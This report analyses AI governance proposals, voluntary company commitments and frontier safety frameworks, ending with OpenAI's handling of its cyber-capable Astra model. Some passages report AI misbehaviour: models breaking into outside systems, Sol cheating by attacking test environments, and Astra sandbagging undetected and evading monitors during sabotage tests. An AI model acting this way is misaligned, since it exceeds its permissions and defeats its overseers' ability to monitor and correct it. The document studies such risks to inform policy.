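Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A most about whether expert-level AI can help make superintelligence safe. Plan A depends on that help, but they think early systems may not be able to solve the problem and may not be trustworthy enough for people to rely on their answers. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people working with such AIs to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce enough evidence to convince leaders to shut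 everything down. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project called a full shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group doesn't recommend a shutdown because it thinks governments would be harder to persuade and the agreement would be less stable.

Neither proposal has much appeal for someone who fears government power more than AI, because inspectors would track chips and, under the draft agreement, researchers too. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

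### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a plan that would require much less trust. The Center for AI Safety summarises it in three parts. Deterrence means that if one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, which they could do by quietly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction and argue that it already describes the position of the leading powers. Nonproliferation means securing chips, information and AI systems so that models usable as weapons don't spread. Competitiveness includes building more AI chips at home.

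If they are right about that, the plan can start to work without negotiation. But somebody has to decide what counts as an aggressive bid. A state that waits for proof may act too late, especially if an intelligence explosion takes weeks, while one that acts on suspicion may bomb a commercial data centre and start a war. Plan A is meant to reduce both dangers with auditors, who can tell an ordinary training run from a forbidden one, and with data centres in third countries. Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of the same deterrent. The comparison suggests that deterrence would be safer alongside an inspection deal than in place of one, though Davidson's doubt about whether leaders would follow through applies either way.

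### Objections to the politics and the forecast

Plan A assumes an unusually wise United States. Alexander admits that in the story, America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kyle Corbitt found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive. He couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if China chose Canada as a soft target.

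Mowshowitz replies to people who say that America or China would never agree by telling them to work on an alternative. That shifts some of the burden to the critics but doesn't answer their objection. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, has a better answer. He argues that governments could carry it out partially or badly and still benefit, because inspection and openness alone would help a lot. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Both could be right if Chinese companies caught up quickly and then slowed down because they had no one to follow.

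The tendency of arms-control deals to decay is a harder objection to answer. The proposal cites it as a reason to hurry, but an agreement that lasted only as long as the Iran deal would end long before 2040. Its only real protection against that is destroying compute, which depends on leaders still believing in the danger after the agreement has lost its support.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that the government might take over AI companies if voters dislike them and politicians believe that superintelligence is a weapon. The plan doesn't include this possibility. The reader doubted that a president who feared AI enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands. Most of the chip controls would work under public ownership too, and the inspections could continue. But nationalisation could defeat one of the plan's main purposes, which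 is to prevent concentrated power by spreading AI across many companies and countries, because one government would own every American developer.

Other critics, such as Timothy B. Lee, reject the forecast itself. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, worried that if the forecast is wrong, a slowdown would delay useful inventions for nothing. Alexander promises skeptics that the slow path would still bring economic growth far beyond anything they expect, but that promise relies on the same forecast. A better reply is that a capability ceiling does little harm if progress never reaches it. If AI progress is slow, Plan A would mostly impose inspections and openness rules, which would be a nuisance and would make companies give up their trade secrets. The draft agreement would do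 much more harm, because its limit is already below the size of existing training runs.

### From a written plan to an adopted one

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, he sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, but they have drafted the full text so that leaders have something to negotiate from if that changes. Alexander gives the same reason for publishing Plan A, citing Milton Friedman's view that whoever has a plausible plan ready in a crisis shapes what happens next.

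To adopt any of these plans, a government would need laws that bind chipmakers, money for inspectors, and an official with the power to stop a training run. For the two treaties, China's government would have to do the same. Some of the preparation could start without China. Kokotajlo suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example to 20%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US government's AI standards centre to lead a consortium with industry to build and test verification technology. That would shorten the wait for monitoring devices, but a US president would still have to decide to make the offer to China, as a fictional president does in Plan A.

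## What companies have promised governments, and what the promises leave out

Until a government adopts one of those plans, the closest thing to an agreed course of action is a handful of promises that AI companies have made to governments. The most important are in three texts. In the 2023 White House commitments, developers promised to test their models before release. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, they promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't reduce far enough. In the 2026 White House Accord, they promised to hire outsiders to check whether their controls work. A plan would need to combine all three promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all three texts, but Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, and xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments.

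### The eight promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and one later signer brought the total to 16. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* sets out the details. The companies promised to:

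1. Test models by having people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave (red-teaming). The tests cover misuse, harm to society and national security threats such as biological and cyber attacks.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Guard the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, with access only for staff who need it and a programme to detect insider threats.
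4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

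An outsider could tell if a company broke some of these promises, for example by releasing a new model without a public report. The last two are almost impossible to break, because nearly any AI company can point to some research on bias and some project in medicine.

The detailed text also narrows the other promises. The watermarking promise excludes anything that people can easily tell apart from reality, including the default voices of AI assistants. Promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the industry's best in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore do not cover GPT-4 or any later model below that level, however many people use it.

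The more serious gap is that the companies promised to test but not to act on the results. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the testing promise under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but there the companies committed only to testing and sharing information. If testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could report this and still release the model without clearly breaking any of the eight promises.

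The companies agreed to start immediately but set no deadlines. The promises were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises arguably still stand by their own terms, even though the administration that obtained them has left office.

A company that broke the commitments would face no set consequence. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers saw a possible exception, since the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

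### Seoul and the promise to stop

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the first version of the Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced together. Nine were from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai.

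All eight of the 2023 promises reappear here in a single paragraph of "current best practices". The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs, the first four of which form a procedure. A company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it will keep risks below them. It also sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back down.

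Suppose a company decides that the risk becomes intolerable when a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Its tests show that a new model can do this. If the company adds filters to block such requests and further tests show that they work, it may release the model. If the filters keep failing, it must neither release the model nor continue developing it. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord contains a promise this strong.

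But the company makes every judgement in that procedure. It chooses the thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted outsiders only "as appropriate". The companies may go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough, so a company can keep the promise even if its assessment is mistaken or self-serving. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. A company that raised a threshold just before a model reached it would have to give its reasons, but could argue it had kept its word.

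The other four paragraphs cover how companies carry out the procedure. Companies promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and money to the work, and to tell the public how they are implementing it. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. In the last paragraph, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

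The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under this definition, a company could stop applying the procedure to a model once it fell behind newer ones, even if it could still help make a weapon.

The companies accepted one firm deadline, which required each to publish its safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The text sets no penalty for missing that deadline or for breaking any other promise. Google signed the text, but the current version of Google DeepMind's framework no longer contains a commitment to pause.

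### The four layers of the 2026 Accord

The Accord is much shorter, at 308 words according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Besides Trump, the signers were Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some later statements list SpaceX as the signatory.

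The signers describe four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
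3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Some news reports made this sound firmer than it is. *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, an agency report in the Tribune, said the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" put them in place. Infosecurity Magazine kept closer to the original, writing that companies "should" establish them.

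The signers write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

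This reading is right about the verbs but slightly too harsh about the text as a whole. Near the end, the signers add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The word "should" also makes sense because the signers are describing what every company that trains frontier models ought to do, and they can't write "will" for companies that didn't sign. So the six committed to the four layers, though they gave no date and didn't define words like "robust" and "independent".

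The phrase "operating as intended" weakens the Accord more than "should" does, because it limits what the auditor has to find out. If a company decides to monitor its AI agents for one hour a day and does so, the control is operating as intended, and the auditor can give it a clean report without asking whether an hour is enough. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two auditors could approve very different levels of protection.

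The signers name a result only in the part about hacking, where a company has plainly failed if its model breaks into another organisation's systems. They had reason to be specific there, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

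Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord has no thresholds and no promise to stop. If an auditor finds that a control has failed, the company is supposed to fix it, but it can release the model in the meantime. Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act, but he was talking about people who misuse the models, not companies that break the Accord.

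### The dates that officials and companies set in December

Trump said on the day of the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December its members met representatives of all six companies and gave the Accord its first deadlines, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

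- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

These were still the latest terms in early December. A company that misses a deadline will face no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

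The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The December deadline for controls only requires a company to announce a process, which it can do without changing how it trains its models. There is no deadline for finishing the first audit, and the published terms don't require a company to name its auditor or release the findings.

### Pledges outside the three texts

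The newest international pledge, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, fills some of these gaps. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies, whereas the Élysée's list had six governments and ten companies. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

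Like the Seoul commitments, these promises are full of qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise to build an off switch but don't say when they would use it. Since Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia didn't sign, four of the Accord's six companies have made no such promise about internal use.

Another American scheme is harder to judge because the White House, which reviewed it with companies in August, declined to publish the text. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, officials and companies worked out a voluntary framework for testing models before release. According to Goryachev's personal website, testing can begin up to 30 days before a model goes public, and Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*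 that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The Paris Call cites the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the 2023 code of conduct, as groundwork. The Chinese company Zhipu signed at Seoul, and a larger group of Chinese developers made separate safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. No Chinese company is on the Dutch government's list for Paris.

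### Eight omissions

The table compares the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord on eight matters that a plan for the AI transition would have to cover. "Partly" means that the text includes a relevant promise but leaves a large gap.

| Matter | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | 2026 White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Absent | Absent | Absent |
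| Publication of audits | Partly: companies publish test results in their own reports | Partly: companies report on implementation but may withhold commercial secrets | Absent: reports go to a board committee |
| Power to stop a release | Absent | Partly: the company promises to stop itself, and nobody else can make it | Absent: the committee sees that problems get fixed |
| Internal deployment | Absent: protects unreleased models from theft but sets no rules for using them | Partly: risk assessment covers the whole life of a model, with no rule specific to internal use | Partly: monitoring covers training and deployment, with no mention of internal use |
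| Pace of AI-led research | Absent | Absent: a company may choose to set a threshold for it | Absent |
| Job loss | Absent: research on risks to society, with no mention of jobs | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Developers who have not signed | Absent | Absent: others may join later | Partly: signers say what every frontier company should do |

None of the 24 entries is "covered", and only six are "partly". The Seoul commitments do best, with three.

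The omissions about AI-led research and internal deployment matter most if the transition is fast. A developer whose models speed up its own research could go through several generations of them before releasing one, but the 2023 promises focus on release. The Accord's monitoring would apply during training, but the Accord wouldn't require a company whose research had doubled in speed to slow down or tell anyone. Anthropic has written a rule for this situation into its own roadmap, so the subject isn't too obscure or technical for a promise.

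Without a penalty, a company that breaks a promise mainly risks embarrassment, and only if people find out. A secret audit without a penalty therefore gives a company useful advice but puts little pressure on it. The Seoul and 2023 texts at least oblige companies to tell the public something. The Accord says its four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but it doesn't offer the public any of the reports.

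The omission of job loss is easier to excuse, because the three texts are mostly about dangerous models and companies might reasonably say that unemployment is a matter for governments. But job loss is central to the AI transition, and governments helped to negotiate these texts. They could have asked, for example, for regular data on which kinds of work customers hand over to AI. Concentration of power is also central to the transition. Under the 2023 and Seoul commitments, companies are expected to protect their unreleased models from theft and from disloyal insiders, but none of the three texts limits what a company or its leaders may do with those models.

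The companies can't do much about developers who haven't signed. Six competitors that agreed to shun an outsider, or to slow down together, might also violate antitrust law. A government could have applied the same terms to every frontier developer, but this would have required a law.

### What critics and defenders make of the Accord

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei, one of the signers, said on the day that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

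The former CFIUS official offers the most useful way to judge the Accord. When CFIUS lets a risky foreign investment go ahead on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official, writing before the companies had agreed any dates, thought the Accord had promising ideas but left it to others to meet these tests. The December deadlines for hiring auditors make the Accord somewhat more verifiable, since people can check that an auditor exists. They don't make it enforceable, and nobody can tell whether the controls are effective until somebody publishes an audit. The former official also objects that the Accord leaves in place the companies' commercial incentive to keep pushing ahead, and the deadlines don't change that incentive.

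David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. The minimum standards are due four months after the signing, so by his measure several generations could appear before the companies have standards for controlling them.

Zuckerberg defended the Accord as a beginning, telling reporters that it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had accepted several layers of audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,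 Londono (2026) similarly considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with other questions still open.

They have a point about who signed. NEPM reported that these companies already take some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to. The Accord may change little for Anthropic, which already submits some of its risk reports to outside review. But Meta and xAI both received an F for existential safety in the July index, and neither joined the Paris Call. If the Accord gets a competent outside auditor into those two companies, it will have achieved something that stricter texts have not.

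Other defenders rely on competition. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district is in Silicon Valley, told Trump that "you cannot trust tech billionaires" to write rules that protect safety or jobs. Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026) replied that the Accord doesn't require trust, because rivals with great technical skill will look for each other's mistakes. It quoted Musk as saying that the companies would be "grading each other's homework".

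The Accord doesn't set up that system, though it might be a good one. The auditor in the third layer is supposed to be independent, and the reports go to the company's own board. The only thing the rivals do together is meet to discuss standards. None of the four layers gives OpenAI the right to see Google's test results or requires it to speak up if it finds a problem.

Townhall also argues, more convincingly, that strict rules could protect the large companies they were meant to restrain, because those companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape any regulation and survive it, while smaller ones may not. But voluntary schemes can have the same effect. In August, smaller labs complained about a voluntary framework whose terms the largest developers had seen but they had not.

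David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, defends self-regulation on principle. Two weeks before the signing, he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for the safety of their own products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has caused, than have the government approve models. Sacks thinks companies that believe AI is moving too fast should slow down without asking for anything in return.

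Liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful, which the Accord does not. It works best for harms that are common enough for companies to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. A company can't compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, and lawsuits would start only after the pandemic.

After the Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks described what he fears from government approval of AI models, in comments quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He predicted that a new federal department would review every frontier model, and that no company could release one until it had dealt with the department's concerns. He expected those concerns to soon extend to misinformation and dissent, as he says they did when officials pressed social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The result,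 he said, would be "a surveillance and censorship state" with much more powerful tools.

This worry has some basis, since officials who can block a model for one reason may well find others. But it is an argument against licensing, and most of what the critics find missing from the Accord doesn't require a licence. Congress could make the audits compulsory, limit them to the areas the signers named, such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and fine companies that skip them. An auditor checking whether a model can design a virus would have no reason to examine what it says about elections.

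The government has also shown that it can block a model without any such department. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics. Sacks gave the administration's side the next day, saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Self-regulation did not stop the government from deciding which models people could use, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand or to cite in contesting the order.

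## How a company's safety framework works

At Seoul, companies promised to hold back models whose risks they couldn't reduce enough, and each company's safety framework sets out how it makes that judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Most follow roughly the same procedure. The company names a danger and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger serious. It then tests its models, adds safeguards to any that reach the threshold, decides whether to release them and reports some of its findings.

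### From a named danger to a public report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions under which the company tracks a danger closely. The danger must be a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities that would lead to it. Three dangers currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders appointed by top management, approves the accounts of how each harm could happen.

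The measurability rule makes sense for a testing programme, but it can keep a danger off the list because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Companies also disagree about what belongs on the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't think the risk met its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation.

OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, though someone still has to decide how much help is "meaningful". A model is Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help.

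The threshold for self-improvement is more precise. A model can become Critical by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. This would be hard to dispute, but OpenAI could confirm it only after months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. OpenAI therefore also lists an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but deciding whether an agent meets that description again requires judgement.

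Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the result as a minimum, since someone may later get better performance from the model. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments. Because the scores don't bind the group, it can act on a danger that the tests missed, but it can also explain away a score that would delay a product.

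A High model needs safeguards before release and strong security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff have to consider both malicious users and a misaligned model. They can limit misuse by training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or restricting access to trusted customers. To address misalignment, they can try to show that the model can't act alone, that it reliably behaves well, or that monitors and restricted permissions would stop it from doing harm.

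For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff choose how to measure whether it works and what pass mark it has to reach, because the framework doesn't set one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the document clearly better than the first version, but complained that without a required level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's defence, the company was writing about models that didn't exist yet, and a pass mark chosen in 2025 might have been tied to the wrong test. But OpenAI could publish the pass mark for each model before running the test.

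The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, which it can redact to protect safety or trade secrets. Since the framework doesn't define a major deployment, OpenAI might never publish a report on a model it used only for its own research. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on the model's level, with some limits on sensitive information.

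### How three frameworks compare

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the table, "2.2" marks entries from the earlier version and "3" marks entries from the rewrite. The Google DeepMind column describes version 3.0 of its framework. METR's comparison used that version and Anthropic's 2.2. OpenAI has kept version 2 as its main framework, though in May it added a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

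| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyberattacks (2.2) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
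| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards (2.2) | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| When to test | At fixed intervals and after large increases in computation (2.2) | Before each covered deployment, and earlier if severe risk seems possible during development | No firm schedule |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (2.2) | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Executives; any independent power to halt is unclear |
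| If safeguards fall short | Delay only with a significant lead over rivals (3) | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical until standards exist | No commitment to pause |
| What it reports | Risk reports every three to six months (3) | Results and reasons for major deployments | Aims to alert governments to serious public risks |

The row on inadequate safeguards matters most for the AI transition, but its count can overstate what companies have committed to, because a framework can mention a halt without obliging the company to carry one out. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, where the Future of Life Institute saw no commitment to pause. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the model could fall below the threshold if a rival had a similar one.

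### How OpenAI handled Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to deal with its framework's top threshold, Critical, for the first time. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for that level. The 2025 version didn't include those standards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

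OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

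The framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and testing met the new rules by 18 August, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later said it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

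OpenAI probably didn't break its own rule as written. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. For a model that OpenAI expects to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI added some. The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable standards, which nobody outside the company has to see or approve.

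On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. So OpenAI never publicly considered Astra both Critical and inadequately protected, even though 25 days had passed since the first warning. A stricter rule would require the halt as soon as a company can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, since that is when it knows least about what the model can do.

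OpenAI accepted real delays. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It postponed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. It also expanded the monitoring of its models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

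The framework doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The two-week pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for the slower pace, and outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused based on Astra's test results alone.

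### The evidence and the release

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

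OpenAI had to decide for itself whether a few such examples amounted to "many" critical systems. It chose the stricter answer, even though that meant more work before release and more restrictions afterwards. This counts in favour of self-regulation, because a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that a few examples were not "many".

The framework leaves as much room for judgement about the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own training, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as automatic filters and account monitoring, to catch them. Staff also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and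 Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't specify how large they had to be.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

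The framework requires the safety case for a High or Critical model to hold up even if the model can undermine its safeguards. OpenAI's main answer was that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol when neither is told to. That is relevant evidence, but a model that can hide poor performance might also be able to fool the tests it depends on. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on reading the model's reasoning.

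OpenAI also chose the release terms, since the framework lists restricted access as a possible safeguard but doesn't require it. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also issued its first public warning almost four weeks before the release, earlier than the framework required, because it ties publication to major deployments.

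The framework's general rules still don't reflect the Astra case. On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but the announcements on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections for research, internal use and release. OpenAI has explained which safeguards it applied to Astra, but this doesn't commit it to applying them to the next Critical model.

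### Grading the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already found this gap when they graded all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They noticed that OpenAI described its security for High models in detail but not for Critical ones. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

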